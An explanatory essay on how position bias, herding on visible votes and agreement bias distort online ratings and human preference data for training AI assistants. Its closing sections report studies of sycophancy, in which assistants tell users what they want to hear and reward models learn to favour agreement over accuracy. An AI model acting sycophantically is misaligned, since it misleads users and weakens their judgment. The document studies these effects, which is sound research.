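Position distorts people's choices most when two items are close in quality. In *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020) worked out how close they have to be. They asked people on Mechanical Turk questions such as how many dots a picture contained, and showed two possible answers in random order, one above the other. People chose the upper answer 52% of the time. For another group, the researchers always labelled the upper answer "most popular", and people chose it 59% of the time.

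Burghardt and colleagues explained these choices with a simple model. A fraction r of people pick at random. Of the rest, a fraction p pick the first answer whatever it is. Everyone else picks the answer closer to their own guess, and a proportion s of these people favour the better answer. If the worse answer is on top, the better one gets the next vote with probability:

r/2 + (1 − r)(1 − p)s

The better answer will gain on its rival only if this is more than one half, which simplifies to:

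s > 1 / (2(1 − p))

Without the label, the researchers estimated p at 0.05, so the better answer needs the support of about 53% of the people who judge for themselves. With the label, the estimate rose to 0.21 and the required support to 63%. An answer that 60% of these people prefer could therefore stay in second place on a site that ranks by popularity and tells people so. If p reached 0.5, no difference in quality would guarantee the right order.

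People who choose at random don't affect this threshold. They made up an estimated 28% of people in the unlabelled version, but they split evenly between the two answers, so they only slow the ranking down. People who always choose the first answer bias the ranking, and more votes don't correct that. In simulations with p at 0.2, a slightly worse answer was often still on top after 20,000 votes, even when both answers had started with the same number of votes. A head start of ten votes made this more likely, and an answer can easily get one by being posted first.

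Guessing the number of dots is very different from judging a review, but it has a correct answer, so the researchers could tell when the crowd had got the order wrong. That is rarely possible with reviews. The model also covers only two options, both in full view. Reviews far down a long page have a further disadvantage because most people never reach them.

### Two answers on one screen

A preference comparison removes that handicap, because the rater sees both answers. It also prevents a lead from growing, because a win doesn't move an answer up a list for later raters. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are usually judging an answer the assistant has just written for them alone, so it can't get the large advantage that a review can get from being posted early.

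Raters may still prefer one side of the screen, but published results with two options differ on which position people prefer. The dot-counting experiment found a 52% preference for the first answer. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman ran an experiment alongside their Stack Exchange analysis, using real questions and answers about English. People in that experiment preferred the second answer when no scores were visible, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

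De Langis and colleagues' mouse-tracking study of 1,000 pairs of assistant answers is the closest match to training data. They shuffled which side each answer appeared on and found no significant preference for either side. They don't report the split, but if they tested it against 50–50, it was about 50.5% to 49.5% across nearly 3,000 choices. A sample that size could miss a preference of a percentage point or two, so the result doesn't contradict the 52% from the dot-counting experiment.

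Shuffling makes a preference of this size fairly harmless. Using the same model and ignoring people who choose at random, suppose that 60% of careful raters prefer answer A, but 20% of all raters simply take whichever answer is on the left. If A is always on the left, it wins 68% of the time. If it is always on the right, it wins only 48%, and the worse answer looks better. If a program shuffles the sides, A wins 58% of the time:

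chance that A wins = 1/2 + (1 − p)(s − 1/2) = 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.58

The preference for the left now reduces A's lead without reversing it. A reward model fitted to such choices would put A ahead by 0.32 points instead of 0.41, so developers would need more ratings to detect small differences.

In the experiment with English questions, people who saw eight answers in random order, without scores, favoured those near the top. They had moved the mouse over answers in every position about equally often, so a lack of attention can't be the whole explanation. Even people who look at everything may prefer what they saw first. Hogg and Lerman's formula doesn't account for this, because in it position affects only whether people look. A developer therefore has more reason to shuffle the answers when raters rank eight on one page than when they see only two.

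Using a language model as the rater doesn't remove position bias either. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that language models are sensitive to the order of options in multiple-choice questions. In that study's test with randomly ordered lists, people showed a stronger position bias than AI agents did. But according to the study, even a weak bias could decide which item wins if earlier choices determine the order that later agents see.

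### The end of the answer

Shuffling which answer appears on which side doesn't correct for the effect of position within an answer, and the raters studied by de Langis and colleagues tended to skip the later parts. They skipped an average of 15.6 words in the answer they chose and 21.7 in the one they rejected. They went back to the chosen answer in 38.4% of trials and to the rejected one in 25.4%. Of the raters who reread anything, 74% finished on the answer they chose, as if to check it before submitting.

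The obvious explanation is that people recognise a poor answer early and stop reading, which is a sensible way to save time if the first half is bad enough. But the numbers would look similar if some raters formed a preference from the opening lines and then gave the other answer less consideration. The researchers didn't test for this, for example by moving the same mistake from the first paragraph to the last.

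The method may also have encouraged skipping, since some people in a pilot study complained that uncovering the text with the mouse slowed them down. But raters might skip more of a longer answer. The answers in the study averaged only about 135 words, and the researchers had left out the longest tenth of the examples.

TripAdvisor shows the opening of a review and hides the rest until the reader clicks. In *Hidden power*, Jabr, Lohtia and colleagues (2022) studied 122,438 restaurant reviews on the site and found that the hidden part did more to attract helpful votes than the visible part. People who click for more are presumably interested in the restaurant and may be more likely to vote, whereas paid raters don't choose whether to read on.

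If raters often miss the ends of answers, the ratings used in training will be a weak signal of what belongs there. A warning or a mistake in the last paragraph may have little effect on the rating. Checking whether raters agree won't necessarily reveal this, because raters who all stop before the same mistake can still agree. In the mouse-tracking study, pairs of raters who agreed had covered 58% of the words and pairs who disagreed had covered 57%. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm the ratings, but it doesn't rule out that raters missed the same problems. They suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of both answers, which would at least give raters a reason to reach the end.

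## Do people copy the votes they can see?

In the 2000s, readers of an Amazon review could see earlier votes before casting their own. Readers are herding if the votes they see pull their own votes in the same direction, for example if a tally of 26 helpful votes out of 32 makes them more likely to click "helpful". Herding would favour a review that got helpful votes early, even if the site never moved it up the page.

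It is hard to tell from ordinary voting records whether people copy the votes they can see. A review that 26 of 32 voters found helpful will probably please its next reader too, even with the tally hidden, because whatever pleased the first 26 people is still there. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains how a randomised experiment avoids this problem. The researchers cast some early votes themselves, on items chosen at random. Those items are no better on average than the others, so if they go on to do better, the extra vote must be the cause.

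### One random vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran this experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down (*Social influence bias*, 2013). They couldn't name the site for legal reasons, but Aral told MIT News that it worked much like Reddit. The study covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave 4,049 of them a single up-vote and 1,942 a single down-vote, and left the other 95,290 alone for comparison.

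The first person to view a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. This increase is relative, so if 50 out of every 1,000 first viewers normally up-voted, 66 would after the fake vote. The comments given a fake up-vote ended with scores 25% higher on average, and according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* (2014), they were 30% more likely to reach a score of 10.

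*Meta*, a LessWrong forum post about the experiment, points out that the site didn't sort comments by popularity, so a better place on the page can't explain this. Later readers down-voted the comments with fake up-votes about as often as the untouched ones, so they didn't correct the fake votes.

Fake down-votes, by contrast, attracted both more down-votes and more up-votes, which roughly cancelled out in the final scores. The down-voted group was less than half the size of the up-voted group, so a small lasting effect would have been harder to detect.

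### Changed opinions and extra voters

A fake up-vote can raise a comment's score by making people think better of it, or by getting more people to vote. Suppose that ten readers would normally vote on a comment, eight of them in favour:

| | Up-votes | Down-votes | Score | Share of up-votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fake vote | 8 | 2 | +6 | 80% |
| More people vote | 12 | 3 | +9 | 80% |
| Opinions change | 9 | 1 | +8 | 90% |

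In the second row, the score rises only because more people vote and people on the site tend to vote up, not because anyone has changed their mind.

Muchnik and colleagues found a mixture of the two. They could tell the two apart because the same users saw many comments and could vote each one up, vote it down or do nothing. If the fake votes had worked only by attracting generous voters, similar users would have voted the same way with and without them. Taylor reports little sign that the fake votes attracted a different type of voter, but the share of up-votes changed within groups of users. So at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

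Turnout may also explain some of the apparent correction of down-votes. Aral thinks people are more sceptical of negative influence and more likely to undo it. But both kinds of fake vote led more people to vote, and most votes on the site were favourable, so a down-voted comment could recover partly because it had caught people's attention.

For helpfulness votes, extra turnout doesn't change the ratio, and neither does extra exposure. But a site that counts only helpful clicks would record 12 instead of 8, even though no one found the review more helpful.

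Herding also varied with the topic. Up-votes led to more up-votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but had no detectable effect in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson wondered in MIT News whether subjective or emotional topics produce more herding, though it isn't obvious why business would be more emotional than economics. The seven topics averaged fewer than 600 up-voted comments each, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Voters' relationships with the commenter also mattered. The site let users mark each other as friends or enemies, and Duncan Watts, a sociologist who studies social influence, interpreted the results as friends voting to offset the down-votes.

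### When nobody repairs the damage

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a similar experiment on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and, after a delay of up to an hour, gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, with equal odds. Four days later the researchers recorded the post's score and removed their own vote from it.

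Among 93,019 posts, one up-vote raised the final score by 11% on average, and one down-vote lowered it by 5%. An up-voted post was also about 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000. The effect was largest among posts that scored well. Most posts gained little or nothing, and at least half finished with a score of 2 or less.

With comments, an up-vote made no significant difference to the average score, but a down-vote cut it by 37%. The group sizes cast some doubt on this result. Comments had equal odds of receiving an up-vote, a down-vote or neither, so the three groups should have been nearly equal in size, as they were for posts. Instead, 35,704 comments received an up-vote, 31,830 a down-vote and 28,952 neither, and these differences are far too large to be chance. If some comments went missing from the data, and the missing ones were unusual, the groups may not have been comparable.

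Reddit uses votes to decide what people see, so this experiment measures the effects of herding and exposure together. Glenski and Weninger attribute most of the gain for up-voted posts to extra readers. Exposure could also explain why the down-voted comments didn't recover. Reddit shows only 200 comments under a post by default, so one down-vote on a busy page may hide a comment from people who would have voted it back up. Down-voted comments stayed visible on the site that Muchnik and colleagues studied.

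### Two sites, one beer

Lederrey and West (2018), in *When Sheep Shop*, looked for herding without casting fake votes. They used the two largest beer-rating sites, BeerAdvocate and RateBeer, which both show visitors a beer's average score and its latest ratings. Sometimes a beer's first rating is very high on one site and very low on the other. If chance determines which site gets the high rating, the two sites provide something close to an experiment on the same beer.

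The researchers matched 12,890 beers that had at least five ratings on each site. Of these, 254 had a first rating in the top 15% on one site and the bottom 15% on the other. They dropped a few at random so that the high first rating was equally often on each site. They also adjusted the scores, because BeerAdvocate's users are more generous and average ratings had risen over the years.

The second rating was about half a standard deviation higher on the site where the first had been high. When these beers were ranked by second rating, the same beer was on average at the 61st percentile on that site and at the 43rd on the other. Among beers with 20 or more ratings, the average score still differed by 0.28 standard deviations between the sites. Some of that difference comes from the first rating itself, which is included in the average, particularly for beers with barely more than 20 ratings.

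The first rating may not have been luck. About three-quarters of BeerAdvocate's users were American, compared with 38% of RateBeer's. If a beer reached American drinkers fresh and European drinkers stale, both its first and later ratings would be better on BeerAdvocate, even if nobody looked at the earlier scores. Lederrey and West checked that high first ratings were split fairly evenly between the sites for the most common styles and countries of origin. This makes a general preference for, say, American pale ales an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out differences that affect particular beers. The gap stayed about the same size over the next four ratings, which could happen either because people copied earlier scores or because of such differences.

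### People who already know the product

An experiment with films found much less lasting damage. For *Culling the Herd* (2016), Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and colleagues worked with a telecommunications company that rents films through its customers' televisions. For 24 weeks in 2012, the company randomly changed the order of films in a "most popular" menu and the number of likes displayed. During that time, 22,043 users rented films from the menu, at prices from $1.30 to $5.20.

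Moving a film up one place raised its weekly sales by about 4%. But films that the company had moved up got 33% fewer likes than films that had reached the same place naturally, and films it had moved down got 30% more. Over time, both groups moved back toward their original places. Rank changes had 84% less effect on the best-known quarter of films than on the others.

Godinho de Matos and colleagues tentatively suggest that people herd less when they have other information. Someone who has seen a film's trailer and heard friends talk about it has less use for strangers' likes than someone reading a comment on breaking news. Money might also matter, since a bad choice cost these customers a few dollars, although the customers who gave the likes had already paid. An earlier experiment they describe points to a simpler reason, which is that people can judge for themselves. Matthew Salganik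 and Duncan Watts displayed songs by unknown bands in reverse order of quality, and the songs still moved back toward their true places over time. The listeners had no outside information, but they could play the songs.

People can check a helpfulness vote in the same way, by reading the review. It is harder for them to check whether the review's claims are true, so strangers' votes may influence them more on that question.

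### What happens with helpfulness votes

None of these experiments used votes on whether a text was helpful. Muchnik and colleagues studied up-votes, as did Glenski and Weninger. The film experiment used likes, and the beer sites collect scores.

In *Exploratory Study on Anchoring*, Nakayama and Wan (2017) tested whether helpfulness votes are subject to anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust it too little. They showed 294 people Amazon's most helpful positive and negative reviews of two printers, two music CDs and two food supplements. Each review appeared with a made-up tally showing that everyone had found it helpful, with one showing that half had, or with no tally. Participants then said whether they found the review helpful.

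The paper's results are much weaker than the claim in its abstract that fake votes could "completely reverse" people's judgments. The researchers divided participants by age, gender, ethnicity, income and use of a mobile phone for shopping, then looked for effects in each group. Twelve reviews and five characteristics make 60 combinations. If each were tested once, chance alone would produce about six results that pass the loosest threshold the researchers used, a 10% risk of a false alarm. They found nine, five of which passed only that threshold, and their method allowed up to six tests per combination, so chance could have produced more than six. The experiment is poor evidence for anchoring, though it doesn't rule it out.

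Studies may find a weak effect partly because participants actually read the reviews. *Which cues influence the perceived usefulness and credibility of an online review?* had 287 people score eight reviews that differed in seven respects. The strength of the argument had the most influence on how useful a review seemed, while the summary rating and the number of reviews had the least. Shoppers skimming many reviews on a phone may rely more on those two numbers.

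The best evidence on real votes for real answers comes from Stack Exchange. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) estimated how far an answer's position, its author's reputation and its earlier votes influence later voters. None of these had been randomised, so the study used a method called instrumental variables. To estimate the effect of early votes, for example, the method looks for something that changes them but is otherwise unrelated to the answer's quality. If later votes change along with it, the early votes are probably the cause. All three signals swayed voters, in some cases twice as much as earlier methods had suggested, and the size of the effect differed between forums. These estimates depend on the assumption that the chosen variables have no other connection with quality, which no test can fully confirm.

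However, *Was this review helpful to you?* found that Amazon voters tend to vote against a wrong ranking. This is the opposite of herding, although it concerns a review's rank rather than the tally next to it. *Do I Follow My Friends or the Crowd?* found both herding and its opposite in film ratings. Later ratings moved toward strangers' ratings or away from them, depending on how popular the film was, but always moved toward friends' ratings.

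### Why copied votes are worth less

Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, treats a review as the truth plus an error, and sorts biases by what they do to the errors. Fake reviews shift the average error. Social influence links one reviewer's error to the next, so the errors stop cancelling out. A standard formula shows how quickly this reduces the value of a large number of votes. If n votes have errors with a correlation of ρ between every pair, they contain as much information as this many independent votes:

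n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of just 0.1 between votes, a hundred votes carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and a thousand carry less than ten would. Real herding is less uniform, because people respond more to some votes than to others, but the formula shows why a tally of 300 may be much less reliable than it looks.

If the first voter on each review is right or wrong at random, herding makes some good reviews look bad and some bad ones look good. A model trained on thousands of such reviews would learn less from each one, but wouldn't necessarily learn a wrong rule. It would learn one if the first votes, or whatever else people were copying, consistently favoured some feature such as length.

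### Raters who judge alone

Lederrey and West propose that sites hide a product's ratings until it has ten, so that the first ten people judge independently. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* similarly suggests concealing such signals until people have voted. Paid raters and users of an AI assistant normally don't see other people's ratings, so they have none to copy.

Independence makes a small panel more valuable. Suppose three raters each have a 70% chance of picking the better of two answers. If they judge separately, the majority will be right 78% of the time:

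0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If the second and third raters see the first one's choice and copy it, the panel will be right only 70% of the time. It will look more reliable, though, because all three will always agree, compared with 37% of the time when they work alone. High agreement between raters is good evidence of reliability only if they couldn't influence one another.

Developers could reintroduce herding without showing raters any votes. The experiments above give some idea of how, but they studied readers, shoppers and beer drinkers, so they don't show how large the effect would be among raters.

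To save time, a developer might have a language model mark one answer as better, then ask the rater to confirm or change that choice. The dot-counting experiment by Burghardt and colleagues is a fairly close parallel. Its "most popular" label led more people to choose the first option, although the label gave no information about which option was correct.

A model's suggestions could do more harm than a random label, because they may all favor the same kind of answer. If two answers are equally good, the model always marks the longer one, and 20% of raters accept whatever it marks, then the longer answer wins 60% of the time. Shuffling which side each answer appears on doesn't help, since the mark moves with the answer. Asking raters whether the suggestion influenced them may not help much either. In a survey cited by Glenski and Weninger, Reddit users said that social influence had little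 effect on their votes.

Suggestions can still be useful if the model detects mistakes that raters miss. A developer could test this by hiding the suggestion from a random share of raters and comparing both groups' ratings with careful expert judgments.

**Rewards for agreement.** A vendor that can't check every judgment might pay a bonus to raters who agree with the majority, or drop those who often disagree. This gives raters a reason to predict the majority's choice instead of making their own, even if they can't see any other votes. A rater might think the shorter answer is better but expect 65% of the others to prefer the longer one. Choosing the longer answer then gives a 65% chance of the bonus, compared with 35% for the shorter one. If everyone reasons this way, the longer answer will win nearly every time, even though a third of the raters prefer the shorter one.

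Voters on a news site have no such incentive, so the 32% increase that Muchnik and colleagues measured can't be used to estimate its strength. Checking raters on questions with known answers avoids the problem when there is a known answer, for example when the vendor has planted a false date in one of the two texts. On questions of tone, the answer treated as correct is usually the opinion of whoever wrote the test, and raters who want to keep their jobs will learn to give that answer.

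Raters who work in the same office or share a chat group may talk about difficult cases. This can improve their judgments, for instance when one of them points out a mistake the others missed. It can also lead them to adopt one person's opinion, so that three ratings reflect only one judgment. The finding that later film ratings always moved toward friends' ratings, but sometimes moved away from strangers', suggests that colleagues may have more influence than an anonymous tally. If raters record their choices before they talk, the developer can see which ones changed and ask why.

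Raters who can't see any votes can still be influenced by the crowd's opinion if they know which model wrote an answer. On Stack Exchange, an author's reputation influenced votes on their answers, and a rater choosing between two answers might similarly favor the one they know comes from the top-ranked model. This matters less within a single product. If ChatGPT's reputation makes all its answers seem better by the same amount, the differences between them stay the same, and only those differences affect training. Reputation would matter if the screen showed which of two answers came from the new version.

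Arena avoids most of this by not naming the models. But its rankings are public, and regular visitors may learn to recognise a model by features such as its usual opening phrase or frequent headings. They could then vote for the model they expect to win.

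## Do people vote for reviews they already agree with?

Even people who ignore everyone else's votes may judge a review by whether they agree with it. Someone who loved a novel may click "unhelpful" under a one-star review simply because they think it's wrong. This agreement bias is hard to measure on review sites, which record what people clicked but not what they thought of the product.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues looked for indirect signs that people vote for reviews they agree with. They compared star ratings with each book's average rating, using the 1,008,466 Amazon book reviews in their data that had at least ten votes. As in Kuan and colleagues' data, reviews further from the average tended to have lower helpfulness ratios, even when the differences were small.

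### Four explanations

Conformity would produce this pattern if voters trusted the consensus and marked down reviews that departed from it. Individual bias would too, if each voter compared the review with their own opinion, because most people's opinions of a book are usually close to the average. Or voters may respond only to quality, and people with unusual opinions may happen to write worse reviews. The researchers also tested an idea from Teresa Amabile's 1983 psychology paper "Brilliant but Cruel", which found that people think negative critics are more intelligent and expert than positive ones. If Amazon's voters thought so too, harsh reviews should be rated more helpful than kind ones.

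Among reviews whose star ratings were equally far from the average, those above it generally had higher helpfulness ratios than those below. This also fits poorly with the conformity explanation, which predicts an equal penalty for both.

Books that divide opinion help to separate conformity from individual bias. The researchers measured division by the variance of a book's star ratings, the average squared distance from the mean. When reviewers nearly all agreed, reviews at the average rating had the highest helpfulness ratios. With more disagreement, reviews slightly above the average did best. Once the variance reached about 3, which on a five-star scale means that most reviewers either loved or hated the book, reviews at the average did worse than those on either side. Voters who wanted to conform would have no reason to favour both sides over the middle. Individual bias would explain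 the pattern, because hardly anyone has a middling opinion of such a book and voters would favour reviews that match their own.

### Two camps of voters

Suppose 60% of voters think a product deserves five stars and 40% think it deserves one. Each voter clicks "helpful" for any review within one star of their own view and "unhelpful" for the rest. The average opinion is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 stars. A three-star review is closest to that average, but it is two stars away from both groups, so every voter clicks "unhelpful".

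If 60% think the product deserves four stars and 40% think three, the same rule has a very different result:

| Stars given by the review | Helpful votes when opinion is split between 5 and 1 | Helpful votes when opinion is split between 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |

In the last column, reviews near the average of 3.6 do best. This pattern looks like conformity, although no voter considered the average. Favourable reviews do better than unfavourable ones in both columns, simply because the favourable group is larger.

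Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues proved a more general version. Let p be the share of voters in the favourable camp, and let f and g describe how opinions are spread within the favourable and unfavourable camps, each with a single peak. If people vote for reviews very close to their own view, the helpfulness ratio of a review giving x stars is roughly proportional to:

h(x) = p × f(x) + (1 − p) × g(x)

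h has a single peak between the two camps' centres when the camps are close together, and a dip there when they are far apart. If the camps have the same bell-shaped spread and the favourable one is larger, the single peak is slightly above the overall average. The model therefore reproduces the Amazon pattern at low, moderate and high variance.

Agreement bias could explain the data, but the researchers don't claim it is the only possible explanation. A lukewarm review of a divisive book may actually be less useful than a strongly positive or negative one. A shopper wants to know whether they will love the book or hate it, and a reviewer who loved or hated it can tell them more about that.

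Amazon's British and German sites had the same patterns as its American one. On the Japanese site, reviews below the average were rated more helpful than those above it when a book was divisive. In the model, this would mean the unfavourable camp is larger in Japan, but the researchers had no separate measure of the camps to check this.

### The same review under two books

The researchers used plagiarism to test whether quality alone could explain the votes. People often copy Amazon reviews from one product to another, and a program found 8,313 pairs of reviews of different books in which at least 70% of the sentences were nearly identical. One reviewer warned buyers that *Sing 'n Learn Chinese* would give them a "thumping, skull splitting migraine headache", and 26 of 30 voters found the review helpful. Almost the same text appeared under *Sing 'n Learn Korean*, where 7 of 11 voters found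 it helpful.

That difference could easily be chance, but thousands of pairs are more informative. If voters responded only to the quality of the text, two copies should have about the same ratio wherever they appear. The researchers sorted the pairs by how far each copy's star rating was from its own book's average. In most comparisons between copies at different distances, the copy closer to the average had a significantly higher ratio, and it never had a significantly lower one. When one copy was above its book's average and the other was equally far below, the one above had the higher ratio wherever the difference was significant.

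So the quality of the writing can't be the whole explanation. Accuracy might be part of it, because the same complaint can be fair to a bad language course and unfair to a good one. Voters who reject it on the good course may know that course. The test also doesn't distinguish conformity from individual bias. There were too few copied pairs to repeat the test on divisive books, which provide the main evidence against conformity.

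### Where a shopper's opinion comes from

Many people who read reviews haven't tried the product yet. Yin, Mitra and Zhang (2016), in *When Do Consumers Value Positive vs. Negative Reviews?*, argue that shoppers form a first impression from the average rating at the top of the page, then favour reviews that confirm it. For these readers, conformity and individual bias are the same thing, because their own opinion comes from the average rating.

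Yin and colleagues tested this on Apple's App Store by recording the votes on reviews of 505 popular apps every day in July and August 2013. This let them compare each review with the app's average at the time of the vote, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues couldn't do because their votes had no dates. Across 7,626 votes, each star of distance from the average cut the odds of a "helpful" vote by 38%, after allowing for the review's length, age, reading difficulty and emotional language. About 76% of votes were helpful, so one extra star of distance would lower a typical review's chance from 76% to about 66%. In a separate analysis of 86,854 reviews that received no new votes that summer, the reduction in the odds was smaller, at 24%.

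The penalty was smaller when an app's ratings varied more. Yin and colleagues estimated from the dated votes that each star of distance cut the odds by about 42% when the standard deviation of the ratings was one star, but by only 23% when it was one and a half. They think varied ratings make readers less confident in their first impression, and so less bothered by a review that contradicts it.

The two-camp model predicts much the same result without any difference in confidence. If users either love an app or hate it, a review's distance from the average rating is a poor measure of how far it is from anyone's opinion. Apps with too few ratings for the store to display an average provide better evidence for the role of confidence. The bias was weaker for those apps, as one would expect if readers had no number to form a first impression from, but this comparison used only a few votes.

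The App Store data may also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether shoppers find positive or negative reviews more helpful. Voters seem to object to reviews that contradict an app's average rating, whether those reviews are positive or negative. Positive reviews were more likely to get helpful votes when the app averaged four or five stars, and negative reviews were more likely to get them when it averaged one or two. At three stars there was no difference.

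Some of the penalty for disagreeing with the average is reasonable. If thousands of people have given an app an average of 4.5 stars, a one-star review probably describes an unusual phone or user, and a sensible reader will give it less weight. But a review that repeats what the average already shows tells the reader little, so readers might be expected to value some reviews because they disagree. Helpfulness votes don't show how much of the penalty is sensible caution and how much is bias.

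### Agreement in preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues examined whether the ratings used to train assistants favour answers that agree with the user. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of Anthropic's preference comparisons and used GPT-4 to describe how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's stated or implied beliefs. These features predicted the rater's choice in 71% of new pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

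Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. The effects were small, with no single feature changing an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who had stated a misconception. One reply agreed persuasively, and the other corrected and explained the mistake. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. This shows that a well-written falsehood can fool people who have no way of checking it. It isn't evidence of agreement bias, because the crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconception themselves.

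Agreeing with a user is also often correct. If someone says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, a good answer will confirm it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to label users' claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on. The model also graded each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Its judgments of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human judges in 92% of 299 test cases.

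They applied it to three sets of human preferences. Anthropic's crowdworkers were told to choose as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena's votes came from visitors to the site, and Community Alignment's came from annotators in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

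| | Anthropic | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

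Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in the Anthropic and Arena data and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which undermines the simple claim that human ratings teach assistants to flatter. But Arena's visitors favoured agreement more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter than when the user was right about a fact, a pattern that justified agreement can't explain.

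Even justified agreement can cause problems in training. If most users in the data are right, answers that agree with the user will usually get the higher rating, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training can then strengthen this preference.

Ratings are one cause of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear or already believe, but they aren't the only one. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

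### Rating an assistant that takes your side

In existing preference data, the agreeable answer may also be better in ways that nobody measured. An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random who gets agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where voters on a Reddit forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with an assistant that either tended to affirm them or didn't.

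People trusted the affirming assistant more and rated its answers higher. A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which covers two of the three experiments, reports a 9% increase in rated quality in both. After discussing their own conflict with the affirming assistant, people rated themselves 25% more "in the right", and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends, than people who had talked to the non-affirming one. Both of these effects were larger in the imagined disputes, and neither changed significantly with a warm or machine-like tone.

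In the imagined disputes, the reply that took the participant's side contradicted the forum's verdict. No one had judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have been right not to apologise. But the higher ratings are still poor evidence that the advice was better, because the assistant had heard only one side.

People may partly know that they aren't choosing based on usefulness. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another assistant to say that their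 choice gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up or a preference comparison usually records only the choice, so a reward model is trained without the reasons for it.

People seem to want only a limited amount of agreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard, with one of four versions of the same model. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the version told to put accuracy before agreement and 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. But the two versions told to be more agreeable did no better than the ordinary one. The ordinary model was already quite agreeable, matching users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time in tests where 50% would be neutral.

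In separate tests, a simulated user kept pushing for wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version ended with 82% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 60% and the most agreeable one with 9%. A developer relying on satisfaction ratings would have had a reason to reject the most accurate version, but little reason to prefer the ordinary version to the most agreeable one. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or how the model expressed it, because their instructions changed both.

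*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) found a similar limit. As replies became more validating, people's trust in the assistant and their view of its competence rose at first, then fell. A participant quoted in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) compared an assistant that always agrees to a "yes man", whom people tend not to take seriously. People may therefore give good ratings to mild agreement but bad ratings to obvious flattery.

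### When the person asking is the only judge

People with different opinions vote on the same review, so when 60% of them want five stars and 40% want one, no review can get more than 60% approval. An assistant writes a separate answer for each person, so it can praise the product to people who love it and criticise it to people who hate it, and all of them may approve.

Who does the rating matters in preference comparisons too. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one supports the user's opinion and the other opposes it, and that raters pick the answer matching their own opinion 70% of the time. If the user is the rater, the supportive answer wins 70% of the time. If the raters are strangers, and 60% of them happen to share the user's opinion, it wins much less often:

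0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

A reward model fitted to the users' own choices would score the supportive answer 0.85 points higher than the alternative. One fitted to the strangers' choices would score it only 0.16 points higher, and if the strangers were evenly split, the two answers would score the same.

Strangers who rate a conversation can still bias the reward model towards whatever most of them believe, regardless of who is asking. Users who rate their own conversations can instead teach it to favour whichever opinion appears in the prompt. Collecting ratings from more users with different opinions doesn't cancel this out, because each user rewards answers that match their own opinion.

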